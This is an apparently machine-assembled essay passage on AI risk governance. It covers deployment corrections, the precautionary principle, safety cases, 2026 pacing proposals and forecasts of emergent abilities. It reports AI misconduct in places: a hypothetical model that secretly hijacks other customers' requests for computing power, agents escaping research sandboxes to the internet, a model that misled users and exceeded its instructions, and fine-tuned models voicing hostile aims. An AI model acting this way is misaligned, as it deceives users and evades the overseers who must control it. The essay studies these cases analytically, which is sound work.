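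Drug regulators also have better means of following up. The FDA can require a company to run further studies after approval. The nearest equivalent for AI is the monitoring duty in the EU's voluntary Code.

### Correcting a model after release

Learning from use does little good unless someone can act on the findings. O'Brien, Ee and Williams set out what a developer could do if a released model proved dangerous in *Deployment corrections* (2023). They expect pre-release tests to miss some risks because a harm may depend on other systems, take a long time to develop, or arise from an improvement that users discover later. The table lists their five kinds of correction and the main conditions each needs to work.

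| Correction | Examples | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block a suspected criminal, or admit only approved customers | Reliable identification, including of people who reach the model through another company's app |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of requests per hour, or the number of apps built on the model | Control over the access point, and a way to stop people from opening extra accounts |
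| Restrict abilities or features | Filter outputs that look like malware, shorten the model's working memory, or switch off fine-tuning | A way to recognise the dangerous ability, and tests to confirm that the change worked |
| Restrict uses | Ban high-stakes applications, or cut off web browsing and other tools | Terms of use that allow it, and knowledge of what customers are doing |
| Shut down | Withdraw the model, cut the power, or delete it | Control of every copy, someone with authority to decide, and backups for customers who depend on the model |

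A developer can combine these measures. If criminals were misusing a model that emergency services also relied on, the developer could cut off everyone except the emergency services. Customers with safety-critical work would still need a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff.

Before any incident, the developer decides what will trigger a correction, who may order one, and how customers' contracts will allow for interruptions. It then monitors the model, responds when a trigger occurs, and tests the repaired model before restoring service. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that several people might have the power to order a halt, as at Toyota, where any worker on the production line could pull a cord to stop it.

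One of their invented cases shows how this could catch a danger that nobody had listed. A user asks a model to develop a drug that works against all viruses. To get more computing power, the model secretly replaces other customers' requests with parts of its own project. Between one and two in the morning, about 15% of its answers have nothing to do with the question, and the figure rises to about 30% over the next hour. Complaints trigger an automatic limit of 3% unsatisfactory answers, and the system cuts off all but a few essential customers. By five o'clock the security team has worked out that something has hijacked the requests. The team's leader follows the company's plan and shuts the model down without waking the chief executive.

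The trigger works because it measures complaints and doesn't depend on a description of the danger, but it would be slow. In the example, only about a tenth of the strange answers reach a person who can complain, and the rest go into other software. If the company measures complaints as a share of all answers, complaints reach the limit only when about 30% of the answers have gone wrong. A model that hijacked 5% of requests might never set off the trigger.

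Correcting a model after release also requires the developer to have control of it. O'Brien and colleagues exclude models with published weights from their plan because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable, and they recommend that developers keep control over access. Learning after release is therefore a weaker argument for publishing a model's weights than for offering the model as an online service.

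Even with full control, a developer may act too late. It can block a user who has obtained the design of a dangerous pathogen, but it can't retrieve the design once the user has circulated it. Automated systems can also do great damage before anyone intervenes. In 2012 faulty trading software cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in less than an hour.

The developer may also be reluctant to act. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model, after three days, before many other products relied on them. Withdrawing a model that thousands of businesses use would cost much more, and customers might move to a less cautious competitor. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want regulators to consider incentives or requirements for developers to prepare corrections, but they still regard prevention before release as the best protection.

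### Using the time before abilities spread

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan put more emphasis on preparing society for the spread of dangerous abilities, because developers cannot recall published weights. They estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the most advanced ones. Restricting the leading models may therefore gain only a few months, which they think defenders should use to prepare.

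Kapoor and Narayanan point to the history of software security. For years, anyone has been able to download programs that search for security flaws on a scale no human could match. Attackers could use them, but defenders had the same tools and better access to their own systems, so the programs became a standard part of defence. They acknowledge that attackers had the advantage for a time in the internet's early years, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites, and that AI could upset the balance again. They consider schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies especially exposed.

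Some of these defences depend on knowing the danger, as when a company that screens DNA orders has to know which sequences are dangerous. Others are more general. A hospital with two months' supply of essential drugs could cope with Heron's early orders, a cyberattack on its supplier or a fire at the factory. For unforeseen risks, these general defences are the most valuable part of the resilience argument, although they cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong.

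Supporters of resilience still see a purpose for tests before release. In their 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor wanted red teams to warn defenders early about what attackers would soon be able to do, so that defenders could prepare. They wanted outsiders to lead this work, because a developer that discovers a dangerous use it cannot prevent must either withhold the model or admit to releasing it anyway. In 2026 they counted voluntary testing before release among the milder forms of government intervention and thought it could give defenders more time if done well. They object much more strongly to licences and bans on open models, which restrict companies and ordinary users because of what criminals might do.

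The plan relies on legislators to provide money, government agencies to share warnings, and thousands of hospitals and schools to repair their systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government's record on this is poor, and that restricting a few companies is politically easier. They also note that an attacker can use a new ability without waiting for an organisation to adopt it. A hospital that needs a year to approve and install a security update would not be ready if attackers got the ability within a few months.

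## The case for limits that do not depend on testing

Learning about AI's risks from its use works only if society can survive the first failures and correct their causes. People who doubt that society will always be able to do this want limits on AI development that apply even when no test has found a danger.

A model can pass every test and still have a harmful ability that none of the tests cover. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports, for example, that employees using a model built for long tasks saw failures that the company's pre-release evaluations had missed.

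If passing tests reveals little about unforeseen risks, other measures have to protect against them. The law could require a developer to show that a model is safe before going further, or to obtain a licence. Companies and governments could also slow or halt the growth of capabilities.

### The precautionary principle

The usual justification for such limits is the precautionary principle. In its weak form, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protection against a serious threat. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, includes this form and limits it to cost-effective measures. The recital in the EU's Code of Practice also uses the weak form. A regulator that follows it may act on incomplete evidence but can still weigh the costs.

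Under the strong form of the precautionary principle, an activity that might cause serious harm must wait until its promoters have shown that it is safe. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and campaigners drew up in 1998, places the burden of proof on the promoters. Taken literally, this would keep every new general-purpose model off the market, since no developer can prove the absence of dangers that nobody has described.

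The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the standard objection to the strong form of the precautionary principle in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). Inaction carries risks too, some of them unforeseen, so the strong form forbids every option, including the ban it seems to recommend. Keeping a model off the market might prevent a disaster, or it might delay a treatment the model would have helped to find. Sunstein thinks the principle appears to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

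The usual reply is that irreversible harm deserves extra weight. A government that waits can still approve a model next year, but one that approves it now cannot undo a resulting catastrophe. Sunstein accepts a version of this reply in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), where he compares precaution to paying for an option. He also points out that delay can cause irreversible losses. One example is a patient who dies before a treatment arrives.

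A simple calculation shows when waiting makes sense. Suppose that a model would bring benefits of $10 billion a year for the next ten years, with a 5% chance of a hidden flaw. The flaw would do its damage in the first year of use, after which the developer would withdraw the model. The developer can release the model now or study it for a year first. With these invented figures, the average results in billions of dollars are:

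| | Release now | Wait a year and learn whether the flaw exists | Wait a year and learn nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairable damage, costing $20 billion | 94.5 | 85.5 | 85 |
| Permanent damage, worth $1,000 billion | 45.5 | 85.5 | 36 |

Waiting a year is worthwhile only if the damage would be very large and the developer would find the flaw in that time. If the developer learns nothing, it loses a year of benefits and takes the same risk later. Nobody can give a figure like the 5% for an unforeseen danger, so this kind of calculation cannot settle whether to wait. It does suggest that anyone who proposes a delay should explain what people will learn during it.

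### Safety cases

A developer can try to meet the burden of proof with a safety case, a method that comes from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a safety case as an organised, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular kind of deployment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also ties the argument to a given context, so a case for using a model in a school would not cover its use in a hospital.

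Suppose the company behind Heron, the hypothetical model, wants to sell it to hospitals for managing their stocks of drugs. Its safety case might rest on three claims:

- Criminals cannot use Heron to take over a hospital's network. The evidence is a set of attacks on an imitation network.
- Heron cannot leave the computers it runs on. The evidence comes from attempts to make it escape.
- Hospital staff can stop Heron within a minute. The evidence is a series of drills.

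Suppose that the imitation network broke down and the testers ran out of time. A rule that stops a model only when a test reveals a danger would let the company go ahead, because no test has revealed one. A duty to present a safety case would keep Heron off the market, because the first claim would have no support. The Model Report in the EU's Code resembles a safety case, except that the company decides whether the report is good enough.

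Even if all three claims are true, Heron's copies might still order drugs too early and cause a shortage. To rule this out, the company would have to add a fourth claim, that its list of hazards is complete. The only available evidence for that claim would be that competent people had searched and found no other hazards.

The company could instead restrict what Heron can do. For example, it could require a pharmacist to approve unusually large orders, as a pharmacy regulator might. This would guard against some dangers that nobody had described, but not against a shortage that built up through many small orders.

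On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. In this later stage, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because models behave in new ways at each level of ability, which makes it hard to write safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

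*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by Bu Shuqing, describes OpenAI's guidelines for how a team trains a model to behave as intended, contains it and monitors it. After the training team has written its case, another employee looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent report with a separate estimate of the risk. The team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody answers a high-priority alert in time.

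The dissent report is OpenAI's best chance of noticing an unlisted hazard, since its author has a reason to look for what the team left out. But that author and everyone with a veto work for the company. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the full set of guidelines a good list to aspire to, but worries about the "enumeration pattern", apparently meaning its reliance on listing hazards. He doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

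At first the guidelines applied only to training. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to employee use, and another before release to customers. The company also considered it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. This restriction limits harm from many kinds of unexpected behaviour, as long as the models stay cut off from the internet.

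### Licences, slower growth and halts

Licensing moves the decision from the company to an authority, which could reject the company's safety case. If the authority based its decision on the same tests, it would miss the same dangers. But it could also require precautions that do not depend on identifying each hazard first, such as strong security and a proven way to shut the model down.

Nuclear power is a common model for this approach. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before resigning, wants AI companies to have backup systems like those of nuclear plants and busy airports, so that one human error cannot cause a disaster. He also thinks that new laws will not be enough without a new science of controlling autonomous systems, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. Anthropic has argued for letting governments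 intervene in the deployment of AI systems that pose significant risks, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

Slower growth in capability would give developers more time to study each generation of models before they build the next. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether people can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. This criterion suits unforeseen risks fairly well, because someone who can follow a model's reasoning may notice a plan that nobody had foreseen.

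OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Scaling laws forecast this kind of measure well, so companies could plan for such a limit, but perplexity is a poor guide to particular abilities. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that different companies' figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures OpenAI published, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

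Others want to halt development. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be developed safely. AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatories. In September 2026 Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until outside parties had approved its safeguards. A permanent ban would need no tests, but both of these proposals allow work to resume once someone has shown that it is safe, so they eventually face the same problem of evidence.

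### Statements and pauses in 2026

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. They did not call for a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

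OpenAI slowed its work in August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face and early evidence indicated that its Astra model might have critical cyberattack abilities. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models OpenAI intended to release. Its largest planned run remained on hold while the company did smaller-scale training and gathered more evidence that its models behave as intended. New monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

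In September Anthropic's chief executive went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and more capable agents could do far more damage than those that attacked Hugging Face. His proposal has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators lasting access much like an employee's.
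2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Amodei wrote that slowing down might allow "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He expects researchers to use that time to study current models, from which he thinks they can learn a lot about what can go wrong. His proposal therefore includes a plan for learning as well as a delay.

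Later that month OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models because one of them had reached the internet through a configuration error. During the pause, teams of its agents tried to break out of the company's research environments and found unknown software flaws that let them escape to the live internet. The company said it resumed work on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, in a statement quoted by Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

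OpenAI also cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it misled users about its actions and went beyond its instructions in internal tests. In this case, testing worked as intended. InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, and that the company said the decision was unrelated to any incident.

OpenAI's training pauses had ended by early December. They show that a leading company can stop briefly and find serious flaws during the pause. But OpenAI paused after problems had become visible, and it decided for itself when to resume. By Anthropic's account, its own delay comes closer to a precaution against dangers that nobody has yet seen.

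Amodei (2026) followed in November with principles for legislation and a list of voluntary steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He believes developers' choices can change the size of the risks. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that careful operation and moderate caution are not enough for the systems Anthropic is racing to build.

### The case against slowing down

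Delay also harms people. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a delay of a year or two would lead to many deaths, though nobody could say in advance who would die. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, so holding back a new model could also leave hospitals and banks with weaker defences.

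A company that stops alone also loses ground to its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Two companies might each prefer that both slow down, but each gains by continuing, whatever the other does. If both act on that incentive, neither slows down. OpenAI says its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it wants common standards so that careful companies do not fall behind. Competition law can make agreements between rivals risky, and Amodei expects that some useful forms of coordination will need government support.

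The same problem arises between countries, because China has little reason to join an agreement meant to keep it behind. Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his proposal an attempt to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony".

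Critics also suspect the leading companies of protecting themselves from competition. A company with large revenues can afford a safety team, extra computing power for monitoring and months of waiting for a licence, but a new competitor may not be able to. If everyone had to stop at today's level, the current leaders would keep their lead. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to suit the companies they govern. If a limit applied only to the most advanced models, smaller rivals could use the time to catch up.

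Slower releases might not slow research either. Elon Musk responded to Amodei's essay by saying that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. If they did, outsiders would have less chance to notice dangers in models that the companies continued to use internally.

The Trump administration opposes slowing AI development, as does Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, and President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal with the words "whoever wins AI wins", according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*. Some companies have asked for more regulation than the administration wants. On 9 September, Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) announced that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do.

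The midterm elections in November made federal legislation more likely, but the president can veto it. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects the Democrats to hold at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so they would need about 40 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Public opinion might help, since Wiblin reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. He sees signs that whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reporting and "kill switches" could win enough votes to override a veto. None of these measures would by itself slow the growth of AI capabilities.

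## How far new abilities can be predicted

Testing duties and limits on development both rest on the belief that nobody can fully foresee what a new model will be able to do. If a company knew before training that its next model could break into hospital networks, it could prepare tests and safeguards, and regulators could warn the hospitals. Researchers disagree about whether surprises are a lasting feature of general-purpose models or come mostly from poor measurement.

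### Smooth error and sudden abilities

Scaling laws forecast a model's *loss*, a measure of its average error in predicting text. When a language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), it gives every possible token a probability. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, averaged over a large body of text. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and 0.9 gives about 0.11.

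The scaling laws that Ganguli and colleagues relied on have a simple form:

loss = (N / c)^α

Here N is the number of parameters, c is a constant and α is a negative number. If α were −0.1, each tenfold increase in N would cut the loss by about 21%. Similar equations hold for training data and computing power. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that these curves have held over a range of more than ten million to one.

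Wei and colleagues focused on abilities that don't follow such a curve. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph, the score stays close to what guessing would achieve until models reach a certain size, then climbs well above that level. A developer who had trained only the smaller models would see a flat line and have no reason to expect the climb.

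One example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, trained with about 3 × 10^23 operations, did no better than chance. Its developers suggested that the model's basic design might be the problem. Google later used about eight times as much computing power to train PaLM, a model of the same general design, which scored above chance.

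Some methods of using a model also help only when the model is large enough. Asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with more than roughly 10^23 operations, so a developer who had tried it on a small model would have concluded that it didn't work.

### How scoring can create a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued instead, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that many of the jumps in ability came from how researchers scored the answers, while the models themselves improved steadily.

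Suppose that an answer is ten tokens long, that the model gets each token right with probability p, and that errors are independent. The whole answer is then right with probability p^10. If a tester gives credit only for a perfect answer, steady progress in p looks like a sudden leap:

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of right tokens out of ten | Chance that the whole answer is right |
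|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

The probability p of getting a token right equals e^(−loss), so the chance of a perfect answer of L tokens is e^(−L × loss). Someone with a scaling law that shows how the loss on these tokens falls with model size can therefore work out how large a model must be before perfect answers become common.

A small test makes the leap look even sharper. At p = 0.5, only about one answer in 1,000 is perfect, so a tester who asks 200 questions would most likely see no perfect answers and report that the ability is absent.

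Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the scoring method can make an ability seem to appear suddenly. They gave four models of the GPT-3 family two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems. When only perfect answers counted, the ability to add four-digit numbers seemed to appear suddenly as the models got larger. When they counted the wrong digits in the same answers, performance improved steadily with size. With many more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods, both of which give a model either full marks or nothing.

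This explains a good deal of the older evidence. For instance, GPT-3's leap in three-digit addition looks more gradual when measured digit by digit. If each answer had three digits and the errors were independent, its accuracy on single digits would have risen from under 22% to 43% and then 93%. That is still a large improvement, but a developer could have predicted it.

For the person using the answer, though, the jump is real. A bank transfer with nine correct digits in a ten-digit account number goes to the wrong account, and malware that is 90% correct may not run. A model can therefore go from useless to dangerous over a fairly small range of p. A smooth rise in p does not slow this change, but someone who had been measuring p could have given a warning.

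To measure p, a tester also needs to know the right answer. That is easy for sums, but there are many ways to break into a network, so the tester has no single correct text to compare with the model's output. And a tester who never thought to ask GPT-3 for computer code would have missed its ability to write it, even with better scoring.

Errors aren't independent either, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. A model that carries incorrectly when adding will get several digits wrong together. They still use the formula because it roughly reproduces the pattern other researchers had reported.

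### Jumps that remain

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, warning that all-or-nothing scores might disguise gradual progress. They found that on six BIG-Bench tasks the loss improved while the ordinary score stayed flat. But they pointed out that some abilities also appeared suddenly on tasks with a single short answer, where there is no partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice marking also hides gradual progress, because a model scores nothing until it gives the right option the highest probability.

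Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of the sets, scores improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four, which contained examination questions and mathematical word problems, the models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2.

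Du and colleagues then rescored the two examination sets by the probability that the model gave to the correct option, which can rise gradually, but the threshold remained. They also used a second continuous measure, the Brier score, which is the squared gap between a stated probability and what turned out to be true, so lower is better. It started to improve earlier, though they doubt that this always reflects progress on the task.

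A developer who knows about such a threshold can predict fairly well when the next model will cross it. But Du and colleagues found theirs by training models on both sides of it. The figure of 2.2 depends on the text they used and how they divided it into tokens, so another company could not use it as is. For an ability that no model has yet shown, nobody knows where the threshold is, or whether there is one.

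Chance also affects which abilities a model gains. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models that differ only in the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. On an addition task, the results fell into two clusters instead of spreading around an average, even under a continuous measure. If large models behave the same way, two training runs that differ only in the seed could produce one model with an ability and one without it, so forecasters could at best predict the probability that the ability will appear.

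*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, including word length and vocabulary. Such small models are far less capable than a system that can attack a network. Still, these results suggest that scoring methods explain many of the early examples of emergence, but probably not all. Other scientists expressed similar reservations in Quanta Magazine's report on Schaeffer and colleagues' work.

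### Predicting scores on particular tasks

Whatever causes the jumps, a developer needs a way to forecast a large model's abilities from small experiments. In the most common method, the developer first predicts the large model's loss from the computing power used to train it, then uses results from smaller models to convert that loss into a score on a task.

This kind of forecast can work under controlled conditions. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) describes an equation that used training compute and the amount of text in the prompt to accurately predict the scores of two versions of Meta's open model Llama 2. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites other work in which accuracy followed simple power laws when researchers kept the training conditions fixed.

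Predictions have been less accurate outside such conditions. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed existing data and found that task scores closely followed a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could reverse or erase the trend. One reason, as *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) points out, is that two models trained with the same computing power can perform differently on a task because they learned from different material.

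In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto proposed another method, observational scaling laws. Training a family of models for each forecast is expensive, so they used about 100 models already published by others. They found that a few underlying factors accounted for most of the differences in the models' test scores, and that these factors rose predictably with computing power within each family. They could use these factors to predict how stronger models would do on harder tasks, including some that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. The method needs published models that already span much of the range of ability, so it works less well for a model far ahead of the others.

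Public test scores can also mislead, because some developers train their models on material that resembles the tests. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* cites evidence that this can make scores appear more predictable and give newer models an advantage unrelated to their general ability.

In January 2026, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* still described reliable prediction of task performance as a challenge. Forecasts are most accurate when the task has been identified, the training recipe stays the same and data are available from many smaller models. Frontier developers often change the recipe between generations, and no one has identified a task to forecast for an unforeseen danger.

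### Changes in behaviour

Scaling laws concern what a model can do and are little help in predicting what it tends to do. One of the clearest surprises of recent years involved such a tendency.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of programming help in which the assistant supplied code with a security hole and did not mention it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight questions selected to bring out misaligned behaviour, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o almost never did so. Because of how the questions were selected, the 20% is a poor guide to ordinary conversations.

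In the controls, a model fine-tuned on secure code behaved normally, and so did one fine-tuned on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to make a model misbehave, and the apparent intention behind it seems to have mattered.

Unlike a jailbroken model, the fine-tuned model can still refuse a direct request for something harmful while giving hostile answers to open-ended questions, as *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explains in its review of the research. A tester who checked only refusals could miss the hostile answers.

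Other teams have reproduced the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports instead of insecure code. The effect is therefore not limited to programming or to OpenAI's models. In one experiment, a very small add-on to a model's weights was enough to cause it.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. It found that the training examples and the unrelated test questions shifted this activity in similar directions, which helps to explain why narrow training affects the answers to those questions. The model's activity before fine-tuning also partly predicted which questions it would later answer badly.

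That last result is encouraging, but it came more than a year after the discovery. By then, Zhang and colleagues knew what kind of behaviour to look for and which questions brought it out. A developer in 2024 would have had no particular reason to ask a coding model about enslaving humanity. The effect matters because many customers fine-tune models for narrow purposes after the developer has tested them. Testers also face the further problem of estimating, from a limited sample, how often a rare behaviour will appear among millions of users.

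### The record of forecasts

People have also tried to predict AI progress by judgment. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions, to predict future AI results. On average, the experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

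Extending a trend line has also underestimated progress. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of cyberattack tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which would make tasks nearly three times as long in a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 the estimated doubling time was 4.7 months, which would make them nearly six times as long, and that the next two models beat both trends. AISI warns that its fitted curve is not a prediction.

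Anthropic measured how much its models could steal in a simulation from vulnerable smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer digital money. The amount was doubling every 1.1 months, and the company's researchers expected the growth to level off eventually. In May 2026 they reported that it had sped up, to a doubling every 0.7 months (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*). The updated test used only 12 contracts, though, so a single valuable one could change the total considerably.

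All these forecasts were too low, but people are more likely to write about an ability that arrives early than about one that fails to appear, so such examples probably exaggerate the tendency to forecast too low. By contrast, OpenAI made a fairly accurate forecast of how well GPT-4 would solve most of a set of programming exercises. It registered the forecast before it finished training the model, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. However, the forecast left out the 15 hardest exercises, and GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest.

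### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected partners. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026).

Anthropic said it had not trained Claude Mythos Preview specifically for security work. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model's security skills came from its training in coding, reasoning and acting independently. A person who understands a program well enough to repair it can often see how to break it, and the same appears to be true of a model.

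Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that early signs during training pointed to very strong general abilities. For the first time, the company spent 24 hours checking a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely, which they began to do on 24 February. The card describes the leap in hacking ability as something Anthropic saw in testing, and doesn't show that the company had predicted how strong the model would be at hacking.

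AISI independently tested Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Before April 2025 no model could complete the expert-level exercises, but Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

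The simulated attack shows both sides of the argument about scoring. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. That improvement was substantial but not shocking. Complete takeovers, which matter most to the company under attack, went from none to three in ten. Someone watching the step count could have guessed that a takeover was getting close, but the date would have been harder to guess because the steps are not equally difficult and a model that gets stuck on one may never reach the rest.

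AISI notes that the simulated network had no active defenders and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The result therefore shows that the model could take over small, poorly defended networks once inside them, but it does not show how the model would perform against a well-defended one.

Earlier trends predicted Mythos Preview's cyber abilities, but not how soon they would arrive. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity tests into an index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. Anyone extending that trend would have expected such a model around November 2026, not in April.

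Mythos Preview's lead was clearest in writing exploits, the programs that turn a flaw into a working attack. On ExploitBench, a test based on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it gained full control in 21 cases. Cheng and colleagues report that no other model did this even once when all of them used the same setup. Epoch AI thinks the evidence for a lead in finding flaws is weaker. Companies found far more flaws after they got access to the model, but they were also spending far more on the search. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, the model found only one minor flaw.

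Anthropic's own index of general ability similarly shows that progress leading up to the model was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the analyst divides the two periods. The company has not published the details, but it attributes the gains to advances by its human researchers, and analysts can't predict new research ideas from a trend line.

Poor measurement also contributed to the surprise. The model solved every challenge that Anthropic ran from Cybench, an older set of hacking exercises, and when it was released, no public test of exploit writing was hard enough to measure its ability. Once all the good models score close to 100% on a test, their scores don't help predict how much better the next model will be.

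The danger was already known, however. Researchers had listed cyberattacks among the main risks of frontier models in 2023, and AISI had been measuring that risk since the same year. The surprise was how soon the danger arrived and how great it was. Mythos Preview is therefore good evidence that developers and governments misjudge the timing of known dangers, but it doesn't show how likely they are to predict a danger nobody has listed.

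### Forecasts written before training

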